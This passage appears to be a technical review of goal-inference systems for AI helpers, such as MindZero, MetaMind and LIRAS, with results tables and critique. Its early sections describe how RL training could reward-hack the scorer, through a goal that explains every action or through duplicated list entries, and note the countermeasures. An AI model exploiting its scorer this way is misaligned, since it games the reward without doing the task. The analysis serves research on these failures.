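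The list is also short, with two goals in the grid world, where there are 28 possible pairs of blocks, and ten in the household. With the best probabilities for a given list, the model's reward is the log of the total score of the goals on it. The best list therefore contains the N most probable goals. The penalty for leaving out the rest is small, only 0.51 for a list that covers 60 per cent of the posterior, whereas KL(p‖q) would be infinite. Zhang and colleagues write in their conference slides that "Mode seeking does not become mode collapse" and that diversity depends on the prior, the multiple hypotheses and the entropy bonus.

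The printed formula counts entries on the list instead of distinct goals, so a model could write "table" twice with a probability of 0.5 each and get the full 0.69 of entropy. Its reward would be −2.12, which is higher than the −2.30 for the honest answer. A program can prevent this by merging duplicates before scoring, as open-ended SIPS does with identical particles. *MindZero* doesn't describe such a step, though its household prompt includes a request for diverse goals.

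### A goal that explains everything

Reinforcement learning trains a model toward whatever earns a high reward, including answers that exploit mistakes in the scorer. The scorer is a planner in the grid world. In the household, it is Qwen3-235B, a language model that estimates how likely each action is under each goal. Zhang and colleagues point out that this model would assign a high action likelihood to a goal containing every possible item. Any item the person picks up is part of that goal, so every action looks reasonable.

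A planner would be harder to exploit. Under that goal, it would have to split the probability of the next step among all the objects, whereas a language model can rate each of those steps as likely.

MindZero uses the prior to counter this exploit. The same language model rates whether each goal makes sense as a household task, and it gives a very low score to putting an apple in the dishwasher or laying a table with wildly mismatched numbers of plates and forks. A goal that includes everything also scores low. Replacing the prior with a uniform one lowered the helper's speedup from 19.1 to 17.0 per cent, so the exploit did limited damage in this experiment.

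The same flaw exists when a language model scores goals at run time, but it matters less there because a proposer that was never trained on the judge's scores has no particular tendency to produce goals that the judge scores too highly. MindZero generates 32 answers to every training prompt, over 20 passes through the data, and training makes any answer that the judge scores too highly more likely the next time.

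### How much it helps

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero on two kinds of assistance. In the first, adapted from Construction, a simulated person wants to put two of eight coloured blocks together on a 10 × 10 grid, and the helper has to work out which two. The second is Online Watch-And-Help, the household test introduced with NOPA. Speedup is defined as in NOPA's tests. The smaller models differ between the two columns because the grid-world versions also take images as input.

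| Helper's goal inference | Speedup in the grid world | Speedup in the household |
|---|---|---|
| MindZero, 4 billion parameters | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| The same models before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| MindZero, 8 billion parameters | 24.5% | 17.4% |
| The same models before training | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

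A 24.5 per cent speedup means the person finishes in about 80 per cent of the steps. The gains over the untrained models are large in both tests, but the comparisons with the larger models are less certain.

In the grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash kept changing their guesses, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block in time. MindZero's prompt, unlike theirs, included a hint that the person always fetches the nearer block first and an instruction to list the blocks in that order. The helper heads for whichever block it thinks the person will leave until later, so the hint may account for some of the 23-point gap.

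In the household, MindZero beats Gemini 3 Flash by 1.4 percentage points on 16 test episodes, and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for the difference. They say they trained and tested in different apartments, but their appendix lists apartment 3 in both sets. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The training can also fail. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached only 4.3 per cent in the household. It couldn't write its answers in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on samples from a larger Llama model. It seems to have learned the poor quality of those samples along with the format.

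Further tests with the 4-billion-parameter model show how much the helper depends on uncertainty about the goal. When the model proposed only one goal, the speedup fell from 19.1 to 10.3 per cent. When it proposed several but trained without the entropy term, the speedup fell to 5.2 per cent. In theory, both versions learn to choose the single best goal, so it is unclear why one produced twice the speedup of the other. Some of the difference could be due to chance, as the tests used 16 episodes.

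### What the saving covers

In the household setting, the 4-billion-parameter MindZero was more helpful than Qwen3-235B and used 201 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 1,102 trillion for Qwen3-235B. MindZero used about as many operations as the same model before training, so training improved its inferences with little or no added computation at run time.

These figures cover only the text that the language models process. They exclude the helping planner, which MindZero borrows from NOPA and which still searches for useful subgoals at every step. They also exclude training, which involves about 6.2 million goals to score (ten in each of 32 answers, for 968 time steps and 20 passes). A helper that scored ten goals per step at run time would need 12,800 episodes of the same length to score as many, although both training and the helper could save work by reusing scores.

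The household version may not be a pure single-pass system either. The appendix mentions that it carries candidate goals from step to step with sequential Monte Carlo, following AutoToM, but doesn't explain how it weights them. If the weights come from an action likelihood, some scoring remains at run time. The low operation count suggests that no large language model does this scoring.

### Twelve people in a simulated kitchen

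Zhang and colleagues also recruited 12 students to play the person in four of the household test tasks. The students worked alone or with one of three helpers, which differed only in the model that inferred the goal.

| Task | Steps alone | With untrained Qwen3-4B | With MindZero | With Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| 8 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
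| 13 | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speedup | | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

MindZero's speedup with people was almost the same as with the simulated person. The untrained model slowed people down on two of the four tasks, and MindZero didn't slow them down on any.

Zhang and colleagues report no significant difference between MindZero and Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.24) and describe their performance as comparable. The study had 12 participants, but the test appears to have used only the four task averages. Treating those averages as the only data gives the published standard errors, about 6 percentage points for each helper, and also the published p value if the test was one-sided. A two-sided test gives about 0.49. With only four data points, the test could miss a considerable advantage for Gemini, so the evidence that the two are comparable is weaker than the number of participants might suggest.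 The same calculation gives a two-sided p of about 0.03 for MindZero's gain over the untrained model, so that result is firmer.

### The missing comparison

Neither the main results nor the appendix compares MindZero with NOPA, or with any method that scores goals at run time, on the assistance tasks. Zhang and colleagues left AutoToM and thought tracing out of those tests because they are too slow for real-time use. But speedup counts simulated steps, and the simulation can pause while a method computes. Testing a slow method could therefore have shown how much less MindZero helps as a result of running faster. In the AutoToM paper, Zhang and colleagues report that their method can support online inference for an agent acting in a simulated world.

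The published figures for NOPA can't fill the gap. Puig and colleagues used the same formula for speedup but wrote it as a fraction, so the 1.29 they report for a helper that knew the goal would be 129 per cent on MindZero's scale. That is far above 19.1 per cent, but the episodes were different, and only NOPA's helper could see the whole apartment. MindZero's tests also included no helper that knew the goal, so it is unclear how much speedup was possible.

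The two approaches do meet on question answering. This table gives accuracy on MMToM-QA, the questions about somebody searching a home.

| Language model | Alone | With AutoToM | After MindZero training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 34.8% | 51.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 41.3% | 54.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42.8% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 54.5% | 67.5% | |
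| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 80.2% | |

For a small model, training on the scores works much better than scoring at run time and takes less computation. Qwen3-4B used 13 trillion operations after MindZero training and 178 trillion with AutoToM. But AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash has the highest accuracy in the table, so run-time scoring is still more accurate when the model doing the scoring is good enough.

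MindZero's small models also beat AutoToM running on Qwen3-235B, the model that had judged their answers in training. Training may average out the judge's errors over thousands of examples, whereas each error can directly affect AutoToM's answer. The small models were also trained on 4,866 two-option questions built from MMToM-QA's training episodes, while AutoToM was not. When AutoToM ran on a small model and the model's output was unreadable, it had to give both options equal probability, which lowered its scores further.

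### Learning from one's own behaviour

As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, MindZero doesn't model recursive reasoning between agents, and in its version of Construction no agent tries to hinder another. In principle, the model could write hypotheses such as "Bob thinks Alice wants the yellow and teal blocks, and wants to stop her". The scorer would then have to run the nested model for every hypothesis in every training answer, so the multiplying computation would move into training. Zhang and colleagues plan to add recursive reasoning in future work. They also note that the input grows with the length of the episode.

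Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *MetaMind*, train networks to infer goals and beliefs in groups of agents, also without a separate planner to score them. Each agent has a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and uses it to plan. The agent's goal is a learned vector, g, and its belief at each step is another vector, b. Training then has three stages:

1. The agent looks back at its own behaviour. One network estimates g from its actions, and a second estimates b from an action and the estimated goal. The agent already has its own g and b, so it can measure the errors without any labels.
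2. It feeds the estimates back into its own policy and checks whether they reproduce the actions it took. This is called cycle consistency, and the loss is the sum over steps of ‖π(b̂, ĝ) − a‖², where b̂ and ĝ are the estimates and π is the policy.
3. It applies the same two networks to its teammates' actions, on the assumption that they act as it would with the same goal and belief.

Cycle consistency in MetaMind, like the action likelihood in MindZero, favors hypotheses about an agent's mind that would have led to the observed actions. MindZero tests hypotheses with an outside scorer, while MetaMind uses the agent's own policy.

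The third stage depends on teammates being similar to the agent, and a theorem in the paper gives the similarity required. For each candidate goal, the agent compares the actions it would have taken with the ones it saw. It is certain to pick the right goal if the teammate's total deviation from how the agent would act is less than half the difference in behaviour between the right goal and the closest alternative. If that difference is 1 unit, the guarantee holds for a total deviation below 0.5. A second result shows that agents who deviate more have to be watched for longer, and the sufficient time grows roughly with the square of the deviation.

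Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind on 13 StarCraft battle scenarios in which each unit sees only part of the map. In nine of them, MetaMind won more often than MARIE, which pools all the agents' information during training, but most of the margins were small compared with the variation between runs. In the scenario with the largest difference, MetaMind won 80.4 per cent of games and MARIE won 72.4 per cent. MetaMind won more often than DCWMC, in which agents learn to send each other messages, in all 13 scenarios.

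The clearest result came from a test that replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run. After a little fine-tuning, MetaMind's median win rate averaged 62.7 per cent over eight scenarios, compared with 25.9 per cent for MARIE. Teams that train together develop habits that a newcomer doesn't share, and inferring what the newcomer is doing seems to help.

These win rates measure only indirectly whether MetaMind inferred anyone's goal correctly. StarCraft teammates also all want to win the same battle, which is an easier situation than Bob secretly hindering Alice. MetaMind estimates what each teammate wants and believes, but has no separate estimate of what a teammate thinks about the agent doing the inferring, so it doesn't supply the recursive reasoning that MindZero lacks.

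### What a check at run time would catch

A trained network applies what it learned from past cases, while a planner computes a plan for the current one. If a maze wall has a new gap, a network trained only on solid walls might still treat a detour around the wall as normal. Puig and colleagues write that inverse planning often outperforms direct prediction in unfamiliar situations because it can generate sensible behaviour under new conditions.

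They wrote this before MindZero, though, and a network trained on a planner's scores may cope better with change. MindZero's experiments provide little evidence on this, because the household tests used the same kinds of chore as the training. The biggest change was from simulated people to real ones, which MindZero handled well.

MindZero writes explicit goals, so a planner could easily be added back to check them at run time. Suppose MindZero gives the table a probability of 0.9 and the dishwasher 0.1 in a kitchen unlike any in its training, and a planner finds that the person's actions have a likelihood of 0.01 under the first goal and 0.08 under the second. With equal priors, the corrected probabilities are 11 and 89 per cent. If the likelihoods were tiny under both goals, the list would probably lack the right one, and the helper could wait. Without the planner's scores, the helper would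 have only MindZero's probabilities, which add up to one whether or not any of the goals fits.

The check can't add a goal that the model left out, and MindZero's training allows such omissions. A program could add a few goals from another source, such as a uniform draw or the list from an earlier step, and score those too.

In the grid world, checking both goals would take two planner runs per step. Checking takes more computation in the household, where the scorer is a language model that uses about 22 billion parameters for each word it processes, compared with 4 billion for MindZero. Scoring ten goals with prompts of similar length would take about 55 times as much computation as producing them. A helper could check only when a mistake would cause more trouble, such as just before it carries the plates to another room.

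## Whether the inferred goal remains open to inspection

Suppose a helper reports a probability of 0.9 that somebody is setting the table and 0.1 that they are loading the dishwasher. The report looks the same whether a planner computed those numbers or a network produced them directly, so a person who wants to check it needs more than the names of the goals. An inferred goal is fully open to inspection if it has four properties:

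- The output contains the goal by name.
- A planner fixes what the name means, by computing what somebody with that goal would do.
- An observer can trace the goal's probability to particular actions.
- Changing the goal changes the predicted behaviour as it should.

Tracing is easy with an explicit planner, because each action has its own likelihood under each goal. The log of the ratio between two such likelihoods is called the weight of evidence:

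weight of an action for g over g′ = log(P(action | g) / P(action | g′))

The weights add up over a series of actions. In the Block Words example, lifting T off W and putting it on P each had a weight of about 2 for "wink" over "pink". The total is about 4, so the two moves together favoured "wink" by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can ask whether a person spelling "pink" might have made those moves.

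*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) used these weights to explain the output of a planner-based goal-recognition program. The explanation for "why this goal?" is the action with the highest weight, and the explanation for "why not that one?" is the action with the lowest. The researchers compared these explanations with those of human annotators in 15 scenarios from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The explanations matched fully in 11 scenarios for "why" and in 14 for "why not".

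| System | Names the goal | Planner fixes its meaning | Traceable to actions | Predictions follow a changed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended SIPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nested hybrid (Construction and Driving) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NOPA | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| LIMP and AutoToM | Yes | No, a language model does | Yes | Only if the language model uses the goal properly |
| ROTE | No, only a routine | No, running the code does | Yes | No goal to change, but a person can edit the code |
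| MindZero | Yes | Only during training | No | Only if a separate planner uses the goal |
| IPOMDP-Net | No | No | No | No inferred goal to change |

ROTE, from Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), is easy to inspect, but its programs may not contain a goal.

A planner takes the goal as an input, so its predictions depend on the goal by construction. A language model's output, however, may not depend on a mental state described in its prompt. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), simulated agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, were given explicit statements of agents' beliefs but failed to use them to interpret what a speaker meant. A newer model may do better, but this needs to be tested.

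### Does the planner keep the goal explicit?

Jha and colleagues describe their nested hybrid as explainable, and contrast it with networks such as IPOMDP-Net, which can produce actions for a given goal but can't infer a goal from actions. The general argument for hybrids has three premises: the planner defines what each goal means, the planner computes the scores, and the network affects only which hypotheses the program tries. If all three are true, a poor network may cause the program to miss a goal, but it can't change how well any goal explains the actions.

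The premise about meaning is the most secure. In Block Words, "pink" is a particular arrangement of blocks, and the planner works out how to build it the same way regardless of what proposed the word. The premise fails when a language model replaces the planner, as in LIMP, because the meaning of "wants to hinder Kevin" then depends on how the model interprets the phrase.

In open-ended SIPS and the nested hybrid, which both divide out the proposal's probability, the planner computes the scores. In NOPA, some of the score comes from the network. In the earlier example, picking up a fork fitted a table for three twice as well as a table for two, but the two goals ended up with equal scores because the network had given the table for two twice as many particles. An observer can trace the eliminated particles to the fork, but nothing in the planner explains why the table for two started with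 more.

In nested reasoning, the network affects the likelihoods the program computes as well as which hypotheses it tries. In Construction, the program always considers both helping and hindering, but it reconstructs Bob's belief from the goals that a network proposes for Alice, so those proposals affect the likelihood of Bob's actions.

In the boulder example, when the observer was 90 per cent sure that Bob thought Alice wanted the flower, his push made it 85 per cent probable that he was helping. If a network proposes only the tree as Alice's goal, the program assumes that Bob thinks she wants the tree, and the same push makes it 94 per cent probable that he is hindering. Both of Bob's possible aims were among the proposals, and the planner scored them correctly for the belief it received. A person could still find the mistake, but only by checking the goals sampled for Alice as well as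 the answer about Bob.

### When the true goal is missing

Even with one agent, a program that never draws the true goal can become confident in a wrong one. Suppose an agent on an open grid, with β at 1, is heading for a distant goal to the north-west. The network proposes four other distant goals, one to the north-east and three to the south-east, with equal priors. The agent takes four steps west and two north. The steps west lead away from all four proposed goals, but the steps north fit only the north-eastern one, so the program becomes confident in that goal.

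| Explanation | Likelihood of the path, per million | Posterior among the four proposed goals |
|---|---|---|
| North-eastern goal | 2.4 | 95% |
| Each south-eastern goal | 0.04 | 2% |
| Steps chosen at random | 244 | not included |
| True goal, to the north-west | 7,300 | not included |

The likelihood before normalising shows that the list is wrong, but the figure of 95 per cent does not. That likelihood is a hundred times lower than it would be for an agent that chose every step at random. The comparison is necessary because the likelihood falls with every action, even under the right goal. An agent heading north-east would take four or more wrong steps out of six only about once in 400 attempts.

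*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between asking which hypothesis is correct and asking whether any of them is. It proposes estimating β along with the person's objective instead of fixing β in advance. If even the best hypothesis fits only with a low β, the right one is probably missing. In the grid example, most of the steps were wrong for the north-eastern goal, so the best estimate of β for that goal is zero, the value for an agent that moves at random.

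Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, applied this idea to a simulated robot arm that helps a person steer it. The arm knew two goals, and the researchers tested it on the best path to a third. The probability of one of the wrong goals quickly went to 1, so a helper that relied on it would have taken control away from the person. The estimates of β stayed low for both known goals. In their method, the person's share of control is

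min(1, 1 / the estimated β for the most likely goal)

The person has full control when the estimate is 1 or less, and a quarter of the control when it is 4. If the estimates for all known goals are below a threshold, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns the missing goal and adds it to its list.

Another remedy is to include a "none of these" hypothesis in the posterior. Suppose this hypothesis predicts random steps and has a prior of 5 per cent, with the rest split equally among the four proposed goals. After the same six steps, "none of these" has a probability of 95 per cent and the north-eastern goal less than 5 per cent. If the agent had instead gone three steps north and three east, the probability of "none of these" would have fallen below 1 per cent.

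These warnings depend on the agent doing something the proposed goals don't explain. Bobu and colleagues note that a person may want something outside the robot's hypotheses and still behave in a way that one of them explains fairly well, so the mismatch looks like slight noise. A low likelihood also doesn't show whether the error is in the list of goals or in the planner. An agent that walked west to avoid a wet floor could set off the same warning even if its goal was on the list.

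Mixing uniform draws into the proposals lets the program reach every goal on a known list, but this is slow if the list is long. Suppose one draw in ten is uniform over 800 goals and the program makes 20 draws after each action. A goal that the network never proposes then has a 0.25 per cent chance of appearing after any one action, and about a 5 per cent chance of appearing within 20 actions. With 45 goals, the chances are about 4 and 59 per cent. The importance weights must use the mixed proposal's probabilities, not the network's alone.

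Drawing new proposals helps when new actions change what the network proposes, as when moving T off W led it to propose "wink". But if the network never learned to propose a particular goal, the program may keep missing that goal however many proposals it draws. When the observed actions are unlikely under every proposed goal, the program could get suggestions from another source, such as a language model or the person it is watching.

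### What a goal label leaves out

A goal determines a reward function only in combination with action costs, and most hybrids fix both those costs and β in advance. The observer then chooses among predefined reward functions. Suppose somebody passes a coffee machine and walks ten steps further to make tea. The label "tea" is correct, but the detour shows only that they probably value tea over coffee by at least ten steps. A helper deciding whether to fetch tea from upstairs or bring coffee immediately needs to know whether they would walk 11 extra steps for tea or 50.

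A planner with the wrong costs can also give a clear but wrong answer. In the first grid example, two steps north raised the probability of goal A to 98 per cent. If the agent wanted B and took those steps to avoid a wet floor that wasn't in the planner's model, the program would still give A a probability of 98 per cent. Every part of the calculation would be visible, so a person who knew about the floor could find the mistake.

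At least one hybrid, LIRAS (Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis), infers graded rewards and costs. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that accepts images, reads the instructions and pictures for a task and writes a model of the world and the agent, including the rewards and action costs the agent might have. An extended version of SIPS then scores those possibilities against the agent's actions.

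In one task, an astronaut crosses several kinds of terrain on the way to a space station and can pick up care packages. The observer must infer how much the astronaut values each package and how difficult each terrain is to cross. Ying and colleagues compared the observer's inferences with people's average judgments in 47 scenarios.

| Correlation with people's judgments | Rewards | Costs |
|---|---|---|
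| LIRAS | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| LIRAS without the inverse planning step | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

In the version without inverse planning, Gemini answered the questions directly from the same written model, so most of LIRAS's agreement with people came from the Bayesian calculation. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that has since been superseded, did about as well as LIRAS on costs but much worse on rewards. The figures measure agreement with people, who may be wrong about what the astronaut wants.

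LIRAS gives the network more influence than open-ended SIPS does, because the network writes the rules that the planner uses. A person can read those rules, but an error in them affects every score. Ying and colleagues found some hallucinations and syntax errors, and had the program try again until it produced a model that ran, though a model that runs can still be wrong.

Some reward functions remain ambiguous even with a good planner. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person showing a robot how to carry a cup past a laptop. They give each feature of the task its own β:

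P(path) ∝ exp(the sum over features of βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(path))

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it while demonstrating. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the probability. If the cup passes the laptop at widely varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright, so the robot has to ask which is true.

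LIRAS also handled mazes in which two players work together, but Ying and colleagues say it can't yet adequately capture complex multi-agent interaction, particularly competition. No hybrid appears to infer graded rewards for agents who are also inferring each other's rewards.

### Named beliefs and desires inside a network

A network can have named variables without a planner. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) trains such a network on simulated pedestrians who visit 24 places in six categories, including food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences, may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed, and never chooses a place they believe is closed.

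The network estimates how much a pedestrian prefers each place from ten earlier journeys. It combines these with five recent journeys to estimate whether the pedestrian believes each place is open. A goal predictor then takes the 24 desires, the 24 beliefs and a vector that summarises the current path. It has no direct access to the other journeys, so any information it uses from them has to pass through the named desires and beliefs, a restriction called a bottleneck.

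The simulator supplied the correct desires, beliefs and goals for training. Those labels give the variables their meaning, but nobody has them for real people. An observer also can't trace a prediction to a particular step in the path, because the network compresses the whole path into one vector.

Doering and colleagues compared this network with one trained on the same labels but without a bottleneck. They also tested a Bayesian model that used the pedestrian's past visits as its prior and incorporated the fact that the simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct destination first.

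| | Familiar pedestrians, 50% of path seen | Familiar, 90% seen | New pedestrians, 50% seen | New, 90% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the bottleneck | 31.5% | 48.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Network with the bottleneck | 36.3% | 58.5% | 36.1% | 60.4% |
| Informed Bayesian model | 34.8% | 67.7% | 40.4% | 71.3% |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy here, but in a separate comparison over five training runs, the network without it was more accurate, at 25.3 per cent against 19.6. Doering and colleagues conclude only that the two are competitive. Once the whole path was visible, the Bayesian model reached 93.1 per cent on familiar pedestrians and the bottleneck network 55.6. The final position reveals the destination, but the bottleneck network averages that position with all the earlier ones.

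The researchers then edited the named variables halfway along a path and checked whether the predicted destination changed. Editing desires worked well. Replacing a familiar pedestrian's desires with a preference for a single category raised that category's probability by an average of 34 percentage points.

Editing beliefs had a much smaller effect. The researchers marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. The destination's probability should have fallen to zero, since pedestrians never go to a place they believe is closed. It fell by 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. After the researchers averaged each pedestrian's results, only the drop for new pedestrians was clearly significant.

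They also made the same kinds of edit in the simulator to see where the pedestrian would then go. The network's first choice matched the simulator's destination 6 to 9 per cent of the time after belief edits and 9 to 22 per cent after desire edits, compared with about 4 per cent for a random guess among 24 places. When the training data contained few false beliefs, marking the destination as closed raised its probability by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. With more false beliefs in the data, the same edit lowered it by about one percentage point.

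The belief variables have clear names but probably have little effect on the predicted goal. Removing them changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so training put little pressure on the goal predictor to use them. The belief estimates were also poor. They were right for 76 per cent of places, whereas calling every place open would have been right for about 85 per cent. However, training deliberately put extra weight on finding the closed places.

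Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, trained a model on real disaster evacuation decisions, without labels for people's beliefs. The model has named beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", and learns how they lead to actions. Without labels or a planner, training can't distinguish a belief from its opposite, because swapping the two throughout the model fits the actions equally well. The researchers used a language model's representations of the belief sentences to settle which of the two each variable stands for. They also compared the inferred beliefs with what people reported about themselves, a way to check the names without a simulator.

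### Do people catch the mistakes?

No study appears to have tested whether people catch errors by inspecting the goals that a neural hybrid infers. The closest is an experiment by Alshehri and colleagues with 280 people and a planner-based program. Participants saw a ship's track on a map and judged which of three ports it was heading for and whether the coast guard should intercept it. One group had no help, and another saw the program's probabilities. A third saw the probabilities and the evidence for them, and a fourth also saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what the ship would have done with a different goal.

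People who saw only the probabilities were worse at judging the destination than people who had no help (p = 0.002). Adding the evidence made people more likely to accept the program's wrong predictions. Adding counterfactuals as well reduced this over-reliance, and people who saw all three judged destinations more accurately than those who saw only the probabilities. But their advantage over people with no help was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), and none of the displays significantly affected decisions about the coast guard.

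Showing people a named goal and its probability can do harm if they accept it too readily. Counterfactual explanations seem more useful. One participant who had them caught an error in which the program reported that a ship was certain to have entered a prohibited area, when the ship was avoiding one. These explanations require a model that can predict what somebody with a different goal would do, and a hybrid that includes a planner can make those predictions.

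In research on teaching robots, Merker and colleagues found that people gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the features it was unsure about than when they watched it move or had no guidance. This shows that naming parts of a reward function can help people supply missing information, but the study didn't test whether they would notice a wrong goal. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), people answered twelve of a robot's questions, then said which preferences they thought it had learned and which it was still unsure about. Researchers could test a goal hybrid in a similar way by leaving the true goal off some of its lists and counting how often people notice, with and without the unnormalised likelihoods on the screen.
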